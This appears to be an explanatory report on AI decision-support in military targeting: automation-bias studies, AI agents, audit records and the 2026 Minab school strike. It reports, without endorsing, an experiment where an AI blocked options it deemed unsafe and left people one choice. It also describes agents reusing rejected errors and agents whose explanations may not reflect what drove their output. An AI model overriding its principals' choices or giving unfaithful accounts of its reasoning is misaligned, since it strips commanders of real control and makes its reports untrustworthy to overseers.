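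Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, according to the paper, which would make algorithm aversion by far the bigger problem, but that figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included any AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

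The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible, but it means an officer can easily mislead them by saying a component has passed its tests when nobody has tested it with the rest of the pipeline. The experiment also could not measure what people overlook when the machine gives no alert, such as a launcher the model never detected.

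Other experiments have produced much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues simulated drone strikes, with 135 people in the main comparison. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, and had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than guessing.

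The difference between 8% and 58% is probably due in large part to whether people could check the answer. The cadets could compare three features of an aircraft with a guide. In Holbrook's drone simulation, the symbol was no longer visible, and participants' average confidence in their own first answer was only 55%. An officer reading a summary without links to the images is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, while one who can open the images is closer to the cadets.

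Reviewers who can see the evidence can still be misled by an AI's suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists looked at 50 mammograms and rated them with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

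The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed to this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people follow bad advice more often when it comes from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies. As Firm A's model improves, analysts will probably catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

People also rely too much on guidance from other people. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. On average, participants followed the wrong guidance in 17.9 cases out of 40 when they thought it came from an AI and 16.7 when they thought it came from other people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Replacing the model's label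 with an analyst's note might therefore change very little. The result is also a good reason to hide each reviewer's verdict from the next reviewer.

Commands can reduce these effects. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which looks at AI in emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on AI when they had only a brief look at the case beforehand, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. Maven could show an analyst the image for a few seconds before the yellow box appears. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports experiments with tissue samples in which a warning made people less likely to adopt a biased system's mistakes as their own. Warnings are easy to give, but an analyst who has only 36 seconds can do little with one.

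### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender rated residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The report also said the army had begun to rely on the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct.

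The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. In a footnote, they call the reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, and attribute the way Lavender was used to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The footnote does not set out the evidence. The accounts may be compatible, because one officer's 20 seconds could have been the last of several checks. But even if the rules required independent examination, officers under pressure may not have followed them.

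The content of a check may matter more than its length. Suppose Lavender produced 1,000 names, nearly all of them men's, and 100 were wrong. Confirming that each person was a man would remove almost none of the 100 errors, even if each check took an hour.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, choosing the confidence level was the most important decision. A commander who lowers it adds many names to the list at once without examining any of them. None of the four checks in the table above covers that choice, so a command needs to record who made it and what evidence about errors they relied on.

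Reviewers in the same war did catch some mistakes. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, draws on an Associated Press investigation to describe a language model that mistranslated an Arabic reference to a payment as one to a payload. The error put people on a target list until someone noticed. Khlaaf still thinks reviewers under pressure mostly rubber-stamp AI output, so decision-support systems differ little in practice from autonomous weapons. Her example suggests that the difference depends on whether the reviewer can read the original text, which here was in Arabic.

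### When AI agents start the work

So far the analyst has asked the models questions. With AI agents, a command could instead give one general instruction, such as "find the remaining launchers in this district". One agent might then detect a gap in the images of one street and send a drone to fill it, without any person having decided to look there. A second might combine the drone's video with intercepted messages, and a third might draft a target nomination.

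The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic, 2026). Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered $100 million in prizes for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, acknowledges that it is unclear how far forces have got in using such agents.

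Agents remove the points at which people would naturally check the work. An analyst who copies a detection into a report might notice that something is wrong. Two agents can exchange results hundreds of times without giving anyone that chance, so the command has to create one, for example by making the software stop and wait for a person before any new object becomes a possible target. Civilian users mostly let agents take only a few steps between human interventions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

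Rejecting an error also becomes harder. The same paper uses "contamination" for a mistake that an agent stores and reuses. The captain might reject the depot nomination because the vehicles there are water tankers. If an agent has already recorded a transporter at the depot in its memory, it may use that record the next day to explain a fuel delivery and nominate the depot again, with more apparent evidence. The captain's rejection therefore has to delete or correct the record as well as stop the nomination.

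*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed one person and several AI agents through three experiments at a civilian laboratory. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. These percentages come from a record of corrections, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and a laboratory is much calmer than an operations centre. Even so, they should worry anyone who expects a single supervisor to catch most of the errors a group of agents makes.

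### Human judgment and automated checks

Davidovic argues that a human decision at the end of the pipeline cannot make up for what agents do earlier. Governments and scholars want human judgment in targeting for several reasons, including safety and the ability to hold someone responsible. For any of these purposes, she argues, the judgment must at least help explain why a force struck one target and not another. Most of that explanation lies in how the pipeline selected and combined the data. If agents decide which sensors to use, which conflicting report to believe and when to consult a person, the commander's approval explains very little about why the target was struck.

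She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer hands over evidence that the accused was nearby and owned the kind of gun used, but withholds a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person in good faith. Understanding the mistake would mean looking at what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

One objection Davidovic considers is that human judgment enters when people build and test the agents. She replies that agents break an instruction into smaller goals and revise them as circumstances change, so the outcome is too far from anything a developer or commander intended. Another objection is that people could supervise the agents as they work. She doubts that anyone could keep up without another AI to interpret what the agents were doing, and the supervisor would then be judging whether the software behaved normally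 rather than whether the depot is a target.

The argument is persuasive for a force making hundreds of decisions an hour, but less so for a decision about a fixed building that can wait until tomorrow, because an analyst has time to open the sources that the agent discarded. Commanders have also always relied on staff to choose what to show them, rather than reading 179 data sources themselves. Agents differ from staff because a staff officer can explain under questioning why a report was left out, and can be punished for it. An agent can also produce an explanation, but nobody can be sure that it describes what determined the result.

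Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents would be unrealistic. She wants governments to limit how far removed human judgment may be from a strike, and to stop treating it as the main safeguard where it has no real effect. She also recommends better testing, and controls that do not depend on a language model to interpret them.

One argument for automated checks is that human reviewers get tired and bored, and at four in the morning they may accept whatever is on the screen. A simple program could compare the coordinates in every summary with those in the original detection, and it would have flagged the four-kilometre discrepancy at the depot in a fraction of a second. It could run this comparison for all 1,000 nominations and also check the age of every database entry. In the X-ray laboratory, an agent caught a human mistake when the person said that no data existed yet but the files were already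 on disk.

Research on fatigue gives this case only modest support. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 active-duty US personnel awake for about 24 hours while they searched sonar images for threats on the sea floor. With software marking likely objects, they found about 79% of the targets when fresh and 78% at the end of the night. They also found about 79% without the software when fresh, but the researchers didn't test them without it when they were tired. The software may have protected them from fatigue, or they may have done just as well without it.

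As the night went on, the participants' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real operations, officers use such ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy an object. A tired analyst may therefore find as many launchers as before but mislead the commander about which ones are certain.

People and programs also tend to catch different errors. In the X-ray experiments, the agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. A targeting command could divide the work similarly. Programs would compare locations, dates and labels across components for every nomination, and people would focus on questions that cannot be answered from the records, such as whether the trucks outside a workshop are delivering rockets or flour.

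Automation can restrict a commander's choices too much. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had six possible responses to a dangerous situation and an AI blocked those it classed as unsafe, sometimes leaving only one. Such blocking can prevent bad choices but, according to the paper, may also undermine the reason for having a responsible person involved. A commander offered only one weapon and one target approves the strike in name only. It would be better for the software to flag a doubtful option, give the reason and let the commander overrule the warning on the record.

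Each automated check also needs a named owner and a plain description of what it covers. A green tick beside the depot might mean only that two sets of coordinates match, but a captain in a hurry could think somebody had vetted the site.

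## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

If a captain took a green tick on the screen to mean that somebody had vetted a depot, an investigator could establish this only from a record of what the tick covered and what else the screen showed. A provenance record sets out which data, model version and person produced each step of a decision. The software has to save it as the work happens, because within days a supplier may update its model and staff may correct the database.

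Supporters of systems like Maven say record-keeping is one of the systems' strengths. People told Manson that such systems could improve accountability because every piece of data carries a tag that others can follow. She added in her interview with Hendrix that the benefit comes more from combining data than from AI.

### What an investigator must be able to recover

The record of a targeting decision should start with the source data and its date. In Fresh Air's *'Sueño Perro' pulls from the unused scraps of Iñárritu's groundbreaking film* (2026), a radio episode that combined a film review with an interview with Manson, she recalls the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The CIA said publicly that it had labelled a map wrongly. After a similar error today, an investigator would need the database entry as it stood on the day of the strike, since someone might correct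 it within hours.

The record must also include each model's exact version and settings. If Firm A's model scores a vehicle at 0.79 and the screen displays only labels scoring 0.80 or more, the analyst never sees that label.

The question an officer types is only part of a language model's input. People at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson they were adding hidden checks that run before the chatbot answers and test the question for problems such as a bias towards escalation. She has not seen these checks work. The record should therefore include the hidden instructions, any documents the software retrieved and the result of each check.

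Records should include the output as the user saw it. Maven's early algorithms in Somalia analyzed each video frame separately, so labels flickered on and off. Early in the war in Ukraine, data sometimes crossed the Atlantic four times, which caused delays of up to eight seconds and occasional partial data loss. When data is lost this way, a server's log could list a warning that never reached the user's screen.

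Recording changes to a value matters as much as recording the final value. Manson describes a 2001 strike in Afghanistan in which the battery of a targeting device ran out. When the device restarted, it replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile hit American personnel. A log of only the final coordinates would make the target look deliberately chosen. A log that also included the original coordinates and the cause of the change would explain the mistake.

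The record should include how long each person spent on the decision, the approver's name, the order that gave the approver authority, and the rules of engagement in force that day. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes something similar for AI agents, whose software would check each act against the law in force at the time.

### A sample record

This invented record covers the nomination of the water depot on 14 June.

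| Time (UTC) | Who or what acted | Input and its date | Version and settings | Output or action | Warning on screen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 06:12 | Firm A's detection model | Satellite image 0417, captured 05:40 | Version 3.2; displays scores of 0.80 or more | A-881: missile transporter, quarry, 0.93. A-882 to A-887: water tankers, city depot, 0.91 to 0.96 | Shadow over part of quarry |
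| 06:31 | Sergeant Vale, imagery cell | Image 0417 | – | Accepted seven labels in 48 seconds | Shadow over part of quarry |
| 07:05 | Firm B's language model | A-881 to A-887; prompt: "Summarise this morning's vehicle detections in 50 words" | Version 5.1; randomness 0.7; hidden instructions, edition 12 | "Missile transporter at city depot with six tankers" | None |
| 07:06 | Firm C's site lookup | Entry D-2051, last checked March 2022 | Version 2.0 | "Vehicle depot, not on no-strike list" | Entry over four years old |
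| 07:19 | Captain Reyes, planning staff | Summary and D-2051 | – | Changed "vehicle depot" to "missile site" and nominated it; summary open 41 seconds, image never open | Age of entry; closed after one second |
| 07:52 | Colonel Hart, engagement authority under order 14 of 2 June | Nomination and legal advice | – | Approved the strike; file open 3 minutes 10 seconds | None |

An investigator could find the main error in minutes, because the record shows the transporter at the quarry at 06:12 and at the depot at 07:05. It also shows that the captain's edit made the depot sound more like a military site, and that the colonel's screen did not display the age of the entry. If Firm B's prompt and answer were all that had survived, neither would have looked odd.

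### Why the pieces are hard to join

Each supplier's software may keep its own time. If the captain's terminal ran fifteen minutes slow, it would log a 07:19 nomination at 07:04, a minute before the summary was produced. Every component should record how far its clock differs from a common reference, and should log the times of capture and processing separately.

Changing identifiers causes a similar problem. If Firm B's software renames A-881 "vehicle 3", the investigator has to match the two by location, which the summary got wrong. The detection should keep its original number throughout the pipeline.

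Some information leaves the software. Manson reports that American staff sometimes sent coordinates to Ukrainian forces through the messaging app Signal, or printed them and carried them over by hand. Printed coordinates lose their identifying tag unless someone writes its number on the page.

The record must contain the language model's original answer, because rerunning the model may not reproduce it. Most models choose words partly at random, and even with randomness turned off, small rounding differences between servers can change a word and everything after it. Reruns are still useful for estimating how often an error occurs. If Firm B's model misplaced the transporter in 8 of 100 reruns, adequate testing should have revealed the problem. But 100 correct reruns would not rule out a fault in the model, since its error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Reruns also require the old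 version, which the supplier may have retired. Staff cannot rely on memory to identify that version, as the conflicting accounts of when Claude left Maven show.

Some logs may be stored on a supplier's servers, and investigators' access to them then depends on the contract. On classified networks, the military often has the logs, but the engineers who could interpret them may not be allowed to see them. Investigators would need help from at least one security-cleared engineer at each supplier. To protect trade secrets, a supplier could let investigators rerun the disputed case on the version of the model used at the time, without giving them a copy.

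Classification can also split a record, because an intercepted call behind a detection may be more secret than the detection. The combined record could then contain only the call's date, its owner and a reference number that a cleared investigator can use to open it. The public would see much less. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's history, reports that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

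Storage is a smaller problem unless the record includes video. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If each record took up 200 megabytes, a day's records would total one terabyte, about the capacity of a laptop. Ten hours of drone video per target, at two gigabytes an hour, would raise that to about 100 terabytes a day. A command could keep only short clips for most rejected targets, but an investigator looking for something the model missed might need the full video. The records also have to be kept for years, since the Dutch inquiry into the Hawija bombing reported ten years after the strike.

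### Who should hold the combined record

| Holder | Advantage | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each supplier and agency, for its own part | Little data has to move | Parts go missing or expire at different times |
| Palantir, as integrator | Its software already handles most of the handovers | It controls evidence about its own product |
| The command that ordered the strike | It knows the circumstances and can act quickly | Officers under investigation control the evidence |
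| The Chief Digital and AI Office | It can compare errors across commands | It may have approved the faulty component |
| An inspector general outside the chain of command | It has the least stake in the result | It may lack engineers, and another store of secrets is another target for spies |

The command needs a working copy of the records to correct errors during the campaign, but it should not have the only copy. The software could immediately send a second copy to the inspector general or, if that is too much data, a digital fingerprint of each record. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any later change to the file produces a different code. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that nobody has altered the record since, though an entry that was false from the start would still match.

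In NATO, the state whose forces carry out a strike should receive its own copy of the records, so that it doesn't have to rely on the alliance's communications agency or Palantir for evidence.

### American requirements

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that its AI should be "traceable". This requires relevant staff to understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation to be open to audit. The principle concerns how developers build and document a system more than what happened in a particular case. A supplier could satisfy much of it with good technical manuals and still keep no record of the captain's edit.

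The principle's current status is unclear. The Pentagon does not appear to have withdrawn it, and the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires systems to follow it. However, that directive mostly does not cover Maven and may have changed since. The department's priorities have also changed. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

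Congress may impose firmer duties. A May 2026 subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would mandate "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" for targeting software. The Pentagon would decide what is appropriate, so the draft does not guarantee any of the entries in the sample record.

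Another provision would create a registry of each AI system's version history, performance and security status. The registry would cover platforms that serve several parts of the department, but not those that serve "a single program, system, or mission application". GenAI.mil clearly fits that description of a covered platform. Maven has users across the armed forces, but a lawyer could call it a mission application and exclude it.

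The draft's most useful proposal is a programme for reporting AI incidents, which would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance, and behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The strike on the depot would qualify, and a misplaced transporter that the captain noticed in time probably would too. Including near misses matters because they are much more common than wrongful strikes and usually leave witnesses willing to talk. An old entry in an ordinary database is harder to classify as an incident, because the draft defines incidents by what an AI system does.

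The defense secretary would designate an official to receive the reports, look for recurring faults and decide whether each case needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. The programme would also need a way to share logs and model information promptly. Only department-wide cases would require a written plan and proof that any fixes were in place before use continued. If the official classed the depot error as local, Firm B's model could therefore keep running in every other command.

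Under the House Armed Services Committee text, service members, civilian staff and subcontractors at any tier could report in good faith without being punished for the report alone. A captain could then admit to a near miss, although investigators could presumably still use other evidence, including the provenance record. The text would also require annual unclassified reports to Congress from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if needed. This wording may have changed before the House passed its bill.

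### Intelligence that no person has handled

Some entries in a provenance record may contain no human name. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who became director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2022, said the agency was sending out geospatial intelligence labeled "machine-generated GEOINT". In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he says that combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know that the intelligence is machine-generated so they can ask further questions. Tom's Hardware later gave June 2026 as the start date, but Whitworth had already described the practice as current.

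The label shows whether a machine analysed an image or only distributed the result. Software generates the label from information in each product. The agency would not release the template, so outsiders cannot tell whether the label identifies the model's version. A commander can learn from such a label that nobody checked the product, but an investigator also needs the name of the official who allowed that class of product to go out unchecked.

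In August 2024 Whitworth said that targeting, warning and safety all depend on being as certain as possible and on keeping an archival record of what the agency observes. He was describing a general standard for intelligence work, not criticising Maven. Machine-generated products can meet that standard if the agency keeps the image and the model's output, but there will be no analyst to question about either. Kraus writes in a review that a "pointed skeptic" of Maven took over the agency in 2022 and came to support the project within a few years. The date and the agency fit Whitworth, but the review does not name him or give the sceptic's reasons, so it is not evidence that he distrusted Maven's records.

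### What a log cannot show

One officer in Manson's history describes rapidly agreeing with an algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A log showing those clicks a second or two apart would be good evidence that the officer did not open the sources, but weaker evidence that the officer failed to recognise the objects, because an experienced analyst may recognise a launcher at a glance.

Longer times are even harder to interpret. Colonel Hart had the file open for more than three minutes but may have spent two of them on the telephone. The captain closed the age warning after a second, perhaps without reading it or because the same warning had appeared on every file that morning. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says it is not enough to know that a human made the decision. She also wants to know whether the person had enough time, and whether they would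 doubt the machine or themselves first.

Investigators have to ask the people involved, preferably within days, and compare the answers with each person's training and other decisions. A command could also require reviewers to write one sentence explaining each approval. With 36 seconds per decision, reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence, so the rule would work better if it applied only to risky targets. Even then, the sentence should cite a specific detail in the source. Captain Reyes could not honestly have written "launch tube visible in image 0417, at the depot" without opening the image.

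## Tracing responsibility for the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Nobody outside the government has seen a provenance record of the strike, but officials, reporters and UN investigators have disclosed enough to trace the error through most of the targeting pipeline. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that relies mainly on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. These officials said they could not share everything, and outsiders cannot yet check their account against the documents.

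### The strike and its victims

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents to come and collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were still waiting when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said this happened at about 10:45, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

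Missile counts differ partly because they cover different areas. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds. Just Security counts three hits on the compound. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, and concluded that the school itself was hit twice, a short time apart. The UN findings are cited here from a summary by YAC News, a minor outlet, titled *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school.

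Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. Minab's prosecutor gave the lower figure in April, including 120 pupils (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). Airwars spent months matching names and identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or under. It puts the total between 157 and 168, and Iranian state media also gave 168. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites an Iranian figure of at least 175 from March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable, because the group identified each person. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although several accounts describe a girls' school.

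The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July he doubted that anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have that missile. A preliminary American inquiry also found in March that US forces were probably responsible. The best-known video is weaker evidence because it shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door rather than the school.

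### The Pentagon's unpublished report

Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command ordered the full investigation, which began in March. On 19 May he told Congress that it was "coming to an end". In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been almost complete for several months.

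In October, sources told Bloomberg that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report back until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. The story, which the Straits Times carried as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, adds that the Pentagon had made no final decision on timing and still described the investigation as ongoing. The Pentagon had apparently not released the report by early December. By contrast, it admitted its error less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

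Central Command carried out the strike and also commissioned the investigation. The Pentagon raised the inquiry to a higher level after the first internal review, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. But the Associated Press reported that Central Command was reviewing the findings in the summer. Even an honest review would be more convincing if someone outside that command conducted it.

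### The old entry and the analyst's note

The school building once belonged to the naval base. According to Just Security, it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Bloomberg's satellite images suggest that work on the dividing walls and entrances finished by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows bright walls, a football pitch and play markings. No American body controlled this first step, but any agency with a later commercial satellite image could have seen the change. The school also had an online presence and appeared in Iranian business listings.

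The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was responsible for the entry that still described the building as military. It oversees the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA therefore knew that its database could be badly out of date, whether or not anyone there knew about the Minab entry.

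When Bloomberg asked about these problems, a DIA spokesperson cited what they described as thorough work by the assigned analysts. No public account identifies the analyst assigned to Minab or gives the date of the entry's last edit. MARS might not have prevented the error either. A newer database could have copied the old label unless its designers had also connected it to the other tools in which analysts recorded what they saw.

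In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the MIDB. Bloomberg describes the analyst's remarks as being about modifications to the site, but a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A remark about a new wall would have been a reason to check the site again, while identifying the building as a school would have been a reason to take it off the target list that day.

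Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter why the Pentagon had ignored the analyst's concerns. This question assumes that somebody read them, but no published account shows that anyone choosing targets did. If the analyst had no practical way to correct the MIDB, the officials who left the two systems unconnected bear most of the responsibility for this step. If a correction procedure existed and the analyst did not use it, the analyst bears some too. Kaine also asked what procedures existed, which is probably the more useful question.

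### Repeated reviews and a hurried list

American staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody updated the database. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Central Command maintains the list of targets that planners select long before a war, and military lawyers scrutinise it. The command could have compared the entry with a recent image at this step. The public does not know who did the reviews or what they looked at. The New York Times, cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery used was seven years old. Even an image from early 2019 would have shown the playground, so either nobody looked closely or the image was older. A reviewer who only compared the target file with the MIDB would have found each time that they agreed.

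It is also unclear whether Central Command asked for the optional vetting of the target. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder could not imagine a commander skipping it on the first day of a campaign. Vetting might still have failed if the intelligence agencies relied on the same entry. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts, so some of the weakness predates Maven and the present administration.

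The next step was to turn the long list into a plan for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said the administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to several minutes. The White House and Hegseth were responsible for the timetable, and Central Command was responsible for telling them what checks it could complete in time.

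Haste explains only part of the failure. If an analyst needed ten minutes to compare a target's file with a recent satellite image, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The school was a fixed building on a list that had been under review for years, so the command could have checked it long before February. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares old and new images. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison for Minab.

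According to Reuters, the UN mission found that US forces chose the target based on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources instead described a supposed Revolutionary Guard facility that planners put into Maven along with other potential targets. Both accounts could be right if someone added a report about the commander to the facility's old entry in Maven. In that case, somebody had handled the Minab file recently and had a particular reason to examine the building. The Pentagon's records should show whether this happened.

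### The checks before approval

Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target. Bloomberg's sources did not know why the staff expected this. The command was responsible for training them and could have asked Palantir, whose employees worked at the command's Tampa headquarters, what the software checked. Nobody has shown that a particular person approved the Minab target because Maven had raised no warning.

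A civilian-harm team might have caught the error independently of Maven. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. The Biden administration expanded them after the Kabul strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that about 166 people were hired. Hegseth later cut several of the teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, Bloomberg reported. ProPublica reports that Central Command, which had kept only one of its ten specialists, refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

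No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. Hegseth is responsible for the cuts, but no public account identifies who made that decision. Reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and nobody can be sure that one would have saved the school. A specialist might well have found the school on a current map, but would have been less likely to find it on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's civilian protection centre in 2024, told the Associated Press that the list was already known to be out of date. Hegseth's cuts stopped the centre's work on updating it.

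The target then got past the people who would normally examine it, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label remained high throughout. A lawyer who received a file describing a Revolutionary Guard facility would have found a lawful target, so Just Security treats the legal review as part of a systemic failure. The same description presumably kept the estimate of civilian deaths low, in which case the strike would have stayed below the threshold at which Hegseth or the president has to decide.

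Someone with engagement authority approved the strike. The Pentagon has not published that officer's name, how long they had to decide or what their screen showed. It is also not known whether anyone reassessed the target between the two hits. The UN mission found that the first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The officer may have had no realistic chance to stop the second missile if the crews had launched both on preset courses, but might have had one if someone was watching the site.

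### How much blame belongs to AI

The question of AI's role came up within days. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article on the site of UNDEF, Argentina's defence university. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request a few days earlier, Air Force Times reported.

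Albergotti wrote on 18 March that people were to blame. Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that human analysts had missed changes in the images and failed to put public information into the database. He thought AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake, since it can take in far more information and a simple internet search would have found the school. His account of where the error began holds up well, but the full investigation had barely started when he also concluded that the early suspicion of AI had been wrong.

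Crootof, the legal scholar who proposed "war torts", argued in April that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was at fault whether or not it included AI. She thought that bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI makes bad data more dangerous by producing results faster and making people more confident in them.

In September, Bloomberg's sources said that some of Central Command's staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, in which people had left the database entry wrong. Staff would then have had less reason to question the entry because it came through software they trusted. But the sources did not say which component staff had relied on. Maven can display an old database entry on a map without any AI, while its ranking software or a language model might have made the entry look more important or more recent than it was. Those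 components have different suppliers and owners.

The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It gives no evidence that the school was among them, and other accounts differ on whether Claude recommended any targets. The New Indian Express is right that the available reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts partly supported this, saying the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information in Maven. They added that users often come to expect things of such tools that are not in the contract.

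### Whether Maven failed

If nobody had required Maven to detect old data, it did not fail to meet its specification. An investigator would ask who should have provided that check and whether anybody had told the people using Maven that it existed. Central Command's process for checking targets did fail, because some of the people involved believed that the software made a check it did not make.

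Palantir may still bear some responsibility, since its employees at the headquarters may have noticed what users believed. A supplier that knows of a dangerous misunderstanding about its product should correct it, even if the contract covers only the software. There is no evidence that Palantir knew. The Pentagon's investigators could find out by interviewing users and reading the training material, and the answer would affect who has to explain this part of the error.

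| What investigators might find | Who should explain it |
| --- | --- |
| Training or sales material implied that Maven checked for old data | Palantir, if it wrote the material; otherwise the office that did |
| Staff assumed it without being told | Their supervisors, who should have taught them what the software checked |
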